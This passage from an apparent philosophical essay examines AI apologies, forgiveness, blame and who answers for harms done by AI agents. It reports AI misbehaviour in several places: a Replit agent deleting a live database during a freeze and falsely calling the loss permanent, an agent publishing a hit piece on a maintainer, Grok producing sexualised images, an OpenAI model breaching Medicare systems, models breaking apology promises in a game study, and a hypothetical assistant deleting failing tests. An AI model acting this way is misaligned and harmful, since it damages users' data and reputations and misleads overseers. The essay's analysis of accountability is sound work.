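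Magnus and colleagues add that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement may not come from any decision expressed in the apology. When Nadia apologises to Tom and later keeps her word, he assumes that the same change of mind explains both. A chatbot might apologise because its training rewarded politeness, and later improve because an engineer fixed a fault.

### Which apologies people like

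Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, a team that includes all three authors of *Chatbot apologies*, tested which apologies people prefer from a chatbot. They showed 162 participants conversations in which a chatbot made one of three errors. It suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, cited an article that didn't exist, or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then repeatedly chose between two of these apologies:

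- a rote one, which was just "I'm sorry";
- an explanatory one, which added how the error came about;
- an empathic one, which said "I'm so sorry" and described the harm it might have done.

Overall, participants preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. For the career advice, though, participants preferred the empathic apology. The explanation there mentioned stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, and some participants saw this as an excuse.

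None of the differences was statistically significant for the invented article. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot told the user that it answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, and then offered her another article. If she took that explanation seriously, she had reason to distrust the second article too.

In every version, the chatbot corrected its error and the user thanked it. The experiment therefore shows which apologies people like once the problem is solved, but not whether an apology repaired anything. On average, participants rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions at only 2.5 out of 7. Those who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, so people can apparently like a warm apology without seeing the chatbot as an agent.

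Studies also find that people respond well to apologies from robots. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found in 2010 that people felt closer to a robot after it apologised, and thought it more competent and likeable. According to Magnus and colleagues, participants who cared about relationships responded particularly well to the apology, while more utilitarian participants responded better to compensation.

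A study by Kim and Song, summarised by Ashktorab and colleagues, found that human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves for an error, while machine-like agents regained more when they blamed something else. A designer could therefore win back trust by matching the explanation to the machine's appearance, whatever had caused the error. Trust regained this way isn't evidence that the machine has become more trustworthy.

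### Whether an apology predicts better conduct

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) examines what language models do after they apologise. The study used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version of the experiment, each player got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got none and the other got 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

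The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, and if so wrote a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's messages, the copies chose again whether to cooperate. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty points. The study ran from August to October 2026 with four models and produced 8,640 records of paired decisions.

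The models differed in when they apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 often apologised for being betrayed. When the copies knew only about the latest round, both copies of Mistral apologised and then defected in all 30 trials of this kind.

The table shows what happened after a model had betrayed a copy that cooperated.

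| Model | Cooperated after apologising (first experiment) | Paid compensation (second experiment) | Cooperated after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 | 5 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

An apology predicts better conduct only if the model behaves better when it apologises than when it doesn't. After betraying the other copy, Claude cooperated 41% of the time if it didn't apologise and more often if it did. Mistral's apologies could predict worse conduct. After a round in which both copies had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their defections so regularly that there were almost no cases without an apology to compare.

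Compensation was no more reliable as a sign of later cooperation. Mistral always paid after betraying the other copy, and then defected again in 12 of the 30 trials. Both copies went on to cooperate in 3 of 14 trials when Claude paid, and in 9 of 16 when it apologised without paying.

The models chose whether to apologise and give away points, so these figures aren't evidence that doing either changed what they did next. The researchers had also made up the previous round, so the copies hadn't really betrayed anyone, and the points they gave away didn't affect any later score. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. Claude sometimes proposed that both players cooperate but named the option that meant defecting, and then chose it. Ufeoshi and colleagues can't tell whether such cases were confusion or strategy, but either way the other player couldn't rely on the message.

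### The deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and said it had panicked. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had destroyed months of work.

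This apology appears to have several of Nick Smith's features. The agent described what it had done, accepted responsibility and expressed regret. But it also told Lemkin that rolling the system back to an earlier state wouldn't recover the data. He tried anyway and, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, wrote that Replit had been wrong and the rollback had worked. So the agent had apologised for a loss it wrongly described as permanent, and Lemkin restored the records himself, using the company's own tool. If he had accepted the apology, he might have started again from nothing.

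He already had some reason to be suspicious. Tom's Hardware reports that before the deletion he had asked the agent to write an email apologising for earlier problems, and that he said the email contained lies or half-truths.

According to documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". If that happened here, Lemkin may have removed the agent's confession from its input when he recovered his data, whereas a person would normally still remember doing something wrong after someone else had put it right.

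Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. NDTV, which described his response as an apology, reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing code.

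Two days after writing that he would never trust Replit again, Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025). He was praising a barrier that should work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that Lemkin had set limits in ordinary language, partly in capital letters, but the system hadn't treated them as lasting constraints. A promise from the agent would have had the same weakness.

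### An apology beside the insult

Replit's agent worked for a company that could answer for it. In February 2026, an agent with no known owner apologised for a blog post it had written about a stranger. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it. Willison (2026) describes how the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February.

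Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. A person who apologised for a published insult without taking it down would convince few people. Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* reports that the attack eventually disappeared. In the meantime, the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

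Unlike many chatbots, this agent had a form of lasting memory. Its personality file contained the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and instructions to read and update its files, which served as its memory. It could have recorded a decision there never to attack a maintainer again, but it could have deleted that decision just as easily in a later session.

The agent's anonymous operator came forward after six days. They denied having ordered the attack or read it in advance, and said they had responded to complaints about it only by telling the agent to "act more professional". Shambaugh calls the operator's apology half-hearted, while Sysdig doesn't count it as an apology. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account is no longer active.

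Outsiders don't know how much the agent did by itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. If a person was behind the attack, that person should have apologised rather than the agent.

Shambaugh compares the agent with a journalist. While covering the story, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had invented. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site issued a correction. Shambaugh thinks this is how things ought to work, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the site had a reputation to win back. He writes that nobody can correct an agent in this way when nobody can trace it and anyone can edit or copy it.

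The agent argued in a comment that operators can't correct an agent the way a boss corrects an employee, because they can do little more than add a note to its instructions. This is a poor defence of the operator, who could have switched the agent off on the first day.

### What forgiving an AI system could mean

Strawson described forgiveness as giving up resentment once the offender has repudiated the attitude behind the wrong. Pamela Hieronymi, whom Magnus and colleagues quote, thinks that accepting an apology "in some way ratifies, or makes real, the offender's change of heart". On both accounts, forgiveness needs an offender who had the wrong attitude, has given it up and is still there to be forgiven.

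If Tom's agent is exempt from blame, Tom has nothing to forgive it for. He may still call it forgiveness when he stops being annoyed, as some users of AI companions do.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte's argument might allow that the agent can show indifference to the truth. If it can, Tom can fittingly disapprove of it. Forgiveness would still have little role, because the kind of blame they describe doesn't require resentment, so Tom may have none to give up. If the agent became more truthful, he would just change his opinion of it.

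It is also unclear what Tom would be forgiving. Suppose the developer releases a new version that no longer reports false bookings. The old version never had a change of heart, because the developer replaced it. If an airline dismisses a rude steward and hires a polite one, a passenger has no new reason to forgive the first steward, though she may have a reason to forgive the airline. Similarly, Tom has no new reason to forgive the old version, but he may have a reason to forgive the developer, which still exists, can admit that it released the agent too early, and can change how it tests the next one.

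A defender of the agent could compare its versions to stages in one person's life. People forgive adults for what they did as teenagers. The comparison would be more convincing if the new version had a record of what the old one did to Tom and could explain why it now acts differently. A new version that knew nothing about Tom could hardly repudiate what the old one did to him.

Forgiving someone could also be defined more thinly, as being willing to cooperate with them again. AI systems can forgive each other in this sense. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, after Gemini betrayed its copy and apologised, the copy defected in 18 of 22 trials when Gemini had not paid, but cooperated in all 8 when it had. Mistral's copy cooperated after only 1 of 30 paid apologies.

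But willingness to cooperate is closer to trust than to forgiveness, and people often forgive without trusting or trust without forgiving. Tom might forgive Nadia completely and still book a taxi next time rather than rely on her. Lemkin welcomed Replit's changes, but that doesn't mean he had forgiven its agent.

### What would count as real repair

Suppose Leila's coding assistant deletes another failing test. Real repair would start with the assistant reporting the deletion before she noticed it, in an account that matched its command log. It would check what a backup could recover before telling her that anything was lost. Then it would restore the test and look for others it had deleted. If she blamed it for a test that Omar had removed, it would tell her that it hadn't removed the test instead of apologising.

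The assistant's later conduct would matter more. Researchers could give it a hundred new tasks in which deleting a test was the easiest way to appear successful. They would put its earlier apology and promise into its memory before a randomly chosen half of the tasks. This would avoid the main weakness of the Prisoner's Dilemma study, in which the models decided when to apologise. The researchers would also have to let the assistant keep its permission to delete tests, since otherwise it could not break the promise. If it deleted fewer tests when it had the promise in memory, even in tasks that looked nothing like Leila's, the promise would be having some of the effect that a person's promise has.

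An assistant that passed would have given Leila much of what the tenth feature requires, whether or not it felt any remorse. But it has no money, so it couldn't pay for the bookings her company lost while the form was broken. She would have to bill the developer for them.

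## What goes wrong when AI systems are only partly included

The developer may refuse to pay Leila's bill on the grounds that the assistant made the mistake. The assistant is a partly included system, which means that it fills some of the roles in blame, praise and repair but lacks what the other roles require. Somebody else has to supply what is missing, and if nobody does, the victim usually does not get it.

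### Blame for something that cannot pay

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, and it linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction well within the 90 days, but Air Canada wouldn't pay. The following February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

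Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt because it had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. Rivers also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was for the fares and the rest for interest and tribunal fees.

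The case is best known for the claim that Air Canada's chatbot was "a separate legal entity". That phrase is Rivers's description of the airline's argument, and the airline may not have used it. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, for example, attributes it to Air Canada. Rivers reports that Air Canada denied liability for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and didn't explain why. He wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument he reports would have covered human staff too, so it didn't depend on the chatbot being especially autonomous.

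Rivers answered that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website. But Moffatt could have won even if the chatbot had been a moral agent. An employee at a ticket desk is a moral agent, and her employer is still normally liable for what she tells customers. If Air Canada's argument had succeeded, Moffatt's only complaint would have been against a chatbot that had no money and that nobody could sue.

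Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist, calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Just as a money launderer passes money through a business to hide that it came from a crime, a company can pass its own decision through an AI system and then say the system did it. Schiavi thinks even limited legal personhood for AI systems would make this easier. He adds that doctors can feel responsible for the results of a decision even when it was justified, and that an AI agent can produce words of regret but can't carry this burden.

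Schiavi is right about the danger, but its main cause is that the party blamed may have nothing to pay with, not that it is a legal person. Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot said even though no one had made the chatbot a legal person. Companies are legal persons, and their victims can often get compensation because companies own things. But when an owner runs a risky business through a company with almost no assets, victims can blame the company, and even win in court, and still get nothing. An AI system that took the blame for its maker would leave victims in the same position, whatever its legal status.

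### An apology that a user ordered

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

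An apology then appeared on Grok's account. It expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter, but xAI itself had said nothing. Orland (2026) points out in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another user had asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced that too, dismissing the complaints as a fuss about pixels and suggesting that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off.

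Many newsrooms reported the apology as if someone had made it. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples. Newsweek said in a headline that Grok had apologised, and Reuters and CNBC attributed explanations of the failure to Grok. Engadget at least put "apology" in quotation marks. User Mag found similar headlines at local NBC and CBS stations. The Arizona Daily Star reported that xAI hadn't immediately responded to a request for comment, and then that the company's chatbot had posted an apology.

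Some reports also repeated Grok's promises. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post in which Grok wrote, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A reader would naturally take "we" to mean the company, but Orland notes that neither X nor xAI had confirmed any fixes were coming. Even Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), which explained that a user had requested the apology, began by saying that Grok had "admitted" making the images.

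Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objects that newsrooms treated generated text as a corporate admission, and argues that Grok cannot apologise at all. The objection doesn't depend on whether Grok can apologise. Grok's account produced a remorseful statement for one user and a contemptuous one for another, so neither was evidence of what xAI regretted or intended to do. A press officer could also draft both statements, but her employer would choose which one to publish, and people could then hold the employer to it.

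The company's position turned out to be very different from the apology. X's safety team gave its first official response on 3 January, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The team offered no apology for how Grok worked. It blamed the users who had prompted Grok and warned them of suspensions and legal consequences. So anyone who had believed the headlines wrongly thought that the company accepted the fault. X did not announce restrictions on editing images of real people until 14 January, after what Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, calls a global backlash.

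### An executive before a parliamentary hearing

OpenAI handled a later failure differently, though only after a long delay. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, during testing. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records. The Straits Times article *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company learnt of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address.

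On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and began with an apology. He said the company should have handled its responsibilities better. He promised that OpenAI would report breaches immediately, monitor the training of new models more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

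Kwon's apology differed from Grok's partly because the people listening could question him. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he had to explain the delay, and he said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. If the company breaks his promises, the inquiry can confront its executives with them. The government is also considering whether the breach broke Australian law, and an apology doesn't protect OpenAI from that scrutiny.

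None of this proves that OpenAI was sincere. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which may be good advice but sounds odd coming from the company whose model got in. Even so, he spoke for a company that could change how it tests its models and pay for any damage. Nobody in either report asked the model to apologise, and it is hard to see what Australians would have gained from its apology.

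The economist John Quiggin, writing on the blog Crooked Timber, thinks the public discussion still put too much weight on the "AI agent". When outages at the telephone companies Telstra and Optus left Australians unable to reach the emergency number, nobody blamed the computers. In the 1960s people routinely did, with the excuse that "the computer made a mistake", but they gradually learnt to look for a badly written program or wrong data. Quiggin wants people to treat agents the same way. If someone asks an agent for medical statistics and it breaks into a government website, then in his view the mistake was made by that person or the company that made the agent, not by the code.

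Quiggin's argument is convincing about Medicare, where the company that built the model was also testing it. It is less convincing as a general rule because it assumes that a human mistake always leads to the harm, and the responsibility gap argument is about harms that don't involve such a mistake. Quiggin himself says that nobody can work out why an agent did something by inspecting a large model's parameters. He could reply, as critics of the responsibility gap argument do, that a company already makes a mistake by releasing such an agent, and after 2026 few developers could claim they didn't know an agent might break into a website.

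### Blame from something that answers to nobody

AI systems also blame and praise people. In its published attack on Scott Shambaugh, the agent MJ Rathbun accused him of prejudice for rejecting its code. Even if the accusation had been true, Shambaugh might still have asked what right the agent had to make it.

This is a question about standing, the right to blame someone, which is separate from whether that person did wrong. If Nadia's friend at the coast, who urged her to break her promise, later scolded her for breaking it, Nadia could fairly tell him he had no right to blame her. She would still owe Tom an apology. Philosophers usually say people can lack standing because they took part in the wrong, because it is none of their business, or because they do the same thing themselves and don't mind.

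R. Jay Wallace and Patrick Todd disagree about why hypocrisy matters. Wallace argues that a hypocrite demands that others submit to blame while protecting himself from it, and so denies that everyone has equal standing. Todd argues that a hypocrite lacks the standing to blame because he isn't really committed to the value he appeals to.

Both accounts count against the agent, for different reasons. It exposed Shambaugh to public blame, but nobody could expose it to blame in a comparable way. Its operator stayed anonymous. A hypocrite can at least stop dodging criticism, but nobody could have made the agent itself suffer a loss of reputation, since someone could restart it under another name. This is the inequality Wallace objects to, even if the agent wasn't trying to protect itself. On Todd's account, the agent would need a commitment to fairness, and Keshet and Fenoglio deny that such systems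 have commitments. Anyone who thinks such systems can have commitments would still have to explain how this agent could be committed to a value it could delete from its own personality file.

Not everyone thinks a critic needs standing to blame. Macalester Bell argues that a fair criticism deserves attention even if it comes from a hypocrite. Someone who agrees with her could treat the agent's post like an anonymous letter and check its evidence. But a named colleague who makes a false accusation risks her reputation, whereas an agent can make a thousand accusations overnight and risk nothing, while each person it accuses has to spend time answering.

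Praise can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Leila's company uses an AI system to rate its dispatchers, and the system recommends Priya for a bonus. Another dispatcher thinks he did better work. If a manager had chosen Priya, he could ask the manager for her reasons and accuse her of favouritism, and colleagues would stop trusting the manager's judgement if she kept praising the wrong people. With the system, he may get a fluent explanation that changes when he rewords the question. If his manager then says that she has no control over the rating, she is using the system to avoid responsibility for the bonus. She could avoid this by checking the rating and defending it as her own decision.

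### Duties without protection

Developers and companies ask a lot of their systems. Leila's assistant has instructions to tell the truth, stay polite when users swear at it and accept correction, but her team has none about how to treat it. If the assistant isn't a moral patient, the arrangement is no more unfair than requiring a lift to carry people. But if it is one, her team would be demanding consideration from it while giving it none.

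The law has held human beings responsible while denying them its protection. In 1855 a Missouri jury convicted Celia, an enslaved woman, of murdering the owner who had repeatedly raped her. Her lawyers argued that state law allowed a woman to resist rape, but the judge refused to let the jury apply it to her, and the state hanged her. Her case shows how unjust it can be to hold someone responsible while refusing her every claim of her own. It doesn't show that an AI system can be wronged, as Celia plainly could.

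Giving an agent duties without rights isn't always unjust, because the agent may have no interests for rights to protect. Semler's conclusions about how people could treat an artificial agent without consciousness depend on her assumption that such an agent isn't a moral patient. If that assumption is false, she has described a moral patient that people may destroy or punish at will and that has to accept this.

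Altehenger and Menges's case for useful blame has a similar weakness. It relies partly on the claim that blame probably can't harm a machine, so it becomes weaker as doubt about that claim grows.

Protecting every system that could be a moral patient, as a precaution, can also hurt people. If MJ Rathbun had had a right to keep running, Shambaugh would have had to wait while somebody weighed its interests against his. A company might also cite a system's supposed interests to keep inspectors from examining or changing it. Wasserziehr worries that treating AI systems as human already serves the companies that make them, and rights for the systems could serve those companies even better.

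The case for a protection therefore depends on how much it would burden people, as well as how likely the system is to need it. Suppose Leila thinks there is a 1% chance that her assistant can suffer. If a colleague torments it for fun, even that small chance is a good enough reason to ask him to stop, because asking takes almost no effort. A rule against ever switching the assistant off would be far more burdensome, especially if it began deleting patients' records. It is harder to decide cases between these, such as whether to let the assistant refuse abusive users when some are frightened patients who need a booking. A large developer faces the same choice for enormous numbers of conversations, so it would repeat a mistake in either direction many times. It also has a financial interest in the decision, and it trains the system whose answers people might want to use as evidence.

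### When the nearest person takes the blame

Machines sometimes take blame, or seem to accept it, in place of the people behind them, but people also take blame for the failures of machines. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

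One of her examples is Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. An account that stops at "pilot error" leaves out the companies that designed this division of work and trained people for it.

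Someone who approves an AI agent's actions can end up in a similar position. Suppose Leila's company has an agent propose changes to patients' bookings, and Omar has to approve 400 of them a day. If he does nothing else for seven hours, he has about a minute for each. One afternoon he approves a wrong cancellation, and Tom misses another appointment. The log records that Omar clicked "approve", but not that the company gave him a job nobody could do carefully.

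Research suggests that people may well blame Omar. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes a study of serious mistakes where responsibility was unclear. Participants gave the human more responsibility when her partner was an AI system than when it was another human, even when judging themselves. The researchers think people see the AI as more constrained, so the human seems to be the one who had a choice. Another study it mentions found that people blame humans more for an AI system's mistakes just because the system has a manual mode.

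These findings seem to conflict with Liu and Li's experiment, in which the human reviewer got less blame as the AI's role grew. But their reviewer also had less and less authority, while a manual mode suggests that the human could have taken over at any time. Perhaps people blame whoever seems to have had a choice. If so, someone who presses an approval button could get a lot of blame even if they had no time to think.

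Companies haven't agreed on who should answer for an AI agent's serious mistakes. In 2026, researchers at the Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee using the agent, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the company that sold the AI, and about 10% weren't sure.

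Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since the right answer could differ from one company to another. But Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders this question, they most often say they have never thought about it. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper report in Báo Hà Tĩnh that relays his remark, adds that 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work only if a person approves it first. Many companies have therefore put somebody in Omar's position, and some may decide what that person is responsible for only after something has gone wrong.

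Entrepreneur also describes an accident at a large American retailer, where an employee used AI to automate emails to customers. Because the employee made a mistake in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Somebody else presumably decided that one person's instructions could reach so many customers without a check. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, the software executive Donna Wilczek says accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". By that standard, the employee would answer for the faulty instructions, and whoever approved the arrangement would answer for the scale of the damage.

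### Whether blame for a machine reduces blame for its maker

Altehenger and Menges would say that laundering is a misuse of blame and no reason to stop blaming machines. People can blame an AI system and its maker for the same harm. If two nurses both forget to check a patient's allergy, neither is less careless because the other forgot too. Quiggin proposes a similar rule for compensation. When nobody can tell whether the user or the developer was at fault, each would be liable for the full loss, and they would divide the cost between themselves. Carro and Lagnado's participants also seemed able to hold a machine and its developer responsible together.

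This reply is right about what people deserve, but blaming machines may still do harm in practice, because people have limited time to hold anyone responsible. A reporter on a deadline may file a story with Grok's apology in it instead of waiting for xAI to comment. A passenger who has argued with a chatbot for an hour may give up before writing to the airline.

The Grok case supports both sides to some extent. News reports carried the apology where a company's statement should have been. But the pressure on the company continued, and X announced restrictions within two weeks. Nobody can say whether it would have acted sooner if the headlines had reported its silence instead.

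It also matters who blames the system. A victim who blames a machine may go on to blame its maker too, and has good reason to if she wants compensation. A company that blames its own system usually has a reason to blame only the system. When Kwon told the inquiry what OpenAI's agents had done, he did not shield the company from blame, because he also apologised on its behalf and accepted questions about its conduct. Air Canada, by contrast, cited its chatbot as a reason not to pay.

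## Keeping AI systems out of these practices

One response to the problems of partial inclusion is to keep AI systems out of blame, praise and repair altogether, and to have a person or a company fill every role. If nobody treated AI systems as possible culprits, a company would gain little by blaming one. Designers would build systems that don't invite people to resent, thank or forgive them, and lawmakers would make sure that some person or company answers for the harm the systems do.

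The policy's main advantage is that it can be adopted before philosophers agree. Nobody knows how to find out whether a machine feels anything, and the argument over whether its states mean anything to it may go on for decades, but Tom needs his transport this month. Whatever the truth about his booking agent, the company that runs it has money, staff and the power to change how it works. And if AI systems are exempt, they lose nothing by being left out.

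### Choosing what to build

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was defending the design part of this policy long before chatbots became fluent. In a 2010 chapter she argued that robots should be slaves, by which she meant servants that somebody owns, though she later regretted the word. Her paper *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018) gives a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People make AI systems, and societies also make and revise their own moral rules.
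2. So whether AI systems owe anything, or are owed anything, isn't a fact waiting for someone to discover it. It depends on what people choose to build and which rules they adopt.
3. Building machines with duties or claims of their own would be bad for people and machines alike. The machines' claims would compete with human needs, and their duties would give their makers somewhere to put the blame.
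4. So people ought not to build machines to which they would owe anything.

The second step is the controversial one. Deciding to have a child doesn't let parents decide whether the child can be wronged. Similarly, if an engineer built something that suffered, people couldn't make its suffering unimportant by adopting a rule afterwards. Bryson's argument works better as advice about what to build than as an account of what people would owe to a machine that already existed.

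It also assumes that developers can leave out moral agency as a separate feature, which may be hard to do. Leila wants a coding assistant that gives its real reasons, reports its own mistakes and keeps its promises a month later. Customers will pay for these abilities, which are also much of what a person needs to answer for her conduct. A developer could therefore move towards building a moral agent just by improving the product.

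### Why an official can answer and a system can't

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply this thinking to government offices. Suppose Tom asks his council for help with travel costs and the council refuses. In the kind of bureaucracy the sociologist Max Weber described, an official made that decision under written rules and answers to a superior, in a chain of responsibility that ends with politicians whom voters can remove. If the council tells Tom that "the AI" refused him, that chain may break. Schmitz and Bryson call a responsibility gap an "ethics sink" when people fail to notice it because they have mistaken something for a moral agent.

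They think an ethics sink always results from how people designed the system or the office around it. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (*Technology and Society*, 2017) makes the same point about Matthias's argument, saying that any responsibility gap would come from a decision to release a machine without assigning anyone to answer for it, not from the machine's complexity.

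Schmitz and Bryson argue that a responsible party must be open to dissuasion, so their case against AI moral agents doesn't rest on consciousness. An official dislikes losing her job or her liberty, and she can't switch that dislike off. An AI system can respond to penalties too, but an operator or an intruder can remove that response, or delete the memory of the penalty, in moments. Floridi and Sanders once proposed "censuring" bad software by modifying or deleting it, but Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more holds the software responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

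This is a good reason not to rely on punishing a system. But like Sparrow's argument about punishment, it counts at most against accountability. Schmitz and Bryson reach their conclusion by assuming that the purpose of holding someone accountable is to maintain or improve society. Anyone who thinks blame should depend on what a person has done, regardless of the good it does, can reject that assumption. They also state that digital systems can *never* rationally count as moral agents. An argument from how easily people can alter today's systems can't support a claim that strong.

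Their practical framework doesn't need the word "never". It has three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
- Make sure that people can check whether the system is working correctly.
- Use AI only where it doesn't stop the office from carrying out the law faithfully or from providing long-term stability.

The second rule doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works internally. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents and check whether it got them right. The first rule protects officials as well as the public. Someone who must answer for a decision needs real discretion over it as well as something to lose. Omar, who approves 400 booking changes a day, has plenty to lose but almost no discretion, so putting his name on the form wouldn't satisfy the framework.

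The reason for the third rule is that officials differ in their moral outlook, and some of them question or report bad instructions. An office that replaced them with one widely used model might carry out orders faster, including orders that somebody should have resisted.

### Schwitzgebel's two policies

In 2023 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed two rules for designers. The first, the *emotional alignment design policy*, is to design AI systems so that ordinary users have emotional reactions that suit the systems' real moral standing. The second, the *design policy of the excluded middle*, is to avoid making systems whose moral standing is unclear, and to make only things that clearly aren't conscious or beings that clearly deserve moral consideration.

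Both policies are about whether a system is a moral patient. Schwitzgebel worries that people might deny rights to a being that deserves them, or make large sacrifices for a thing that has no interests.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out difficulties with each proposal in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as human. Designers can't match users' feelings to a system's standing without some idea of what that standing is. Anyone trying to build a clearly sentient machine would probably first build machines whose sentience is unclear, which Freire and colleagues take as an argument against trying.

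One can adapt the first policy to responsibility fairly easily by requiring that a system invite resentment, gratitude or forgiveness only so far as it can merit them. But the original and adapted versions may have different implications for the same machine. A system that could suffer but couldn't understand a moral demand would be in something like an infant's position, so its designers should make it invite sympathy but not apologise.

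The second policy changes more. A middle position on responsibility needn't be unclear, since a being could be answerable for what it does without being accountable for it. Unclear cases are also easier to manage, because a company can undertake to answer for everything a system does even if nobody can tell whether the system is responsible, just as employers answer for staff who are plainly moral agents. Nobody can take over a system's pain in the same way. So people who want to keep AI systems out of blame and repair can still build systems whose responsibility is unclear, as long as someone else has agreed to answer for what those systems do.

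### Saying sorry or reporting an error

These policies affect decisions as small as what Tom's agent should write when he complains about the missed appointment. It could write that it is so sorry for letting him down and will check every booking from now on. Or it could report that no booking exists and that the confirmation was false, name the person on the support desk who will arrange new transport by three o'clock, and explain how he can claim his costs.

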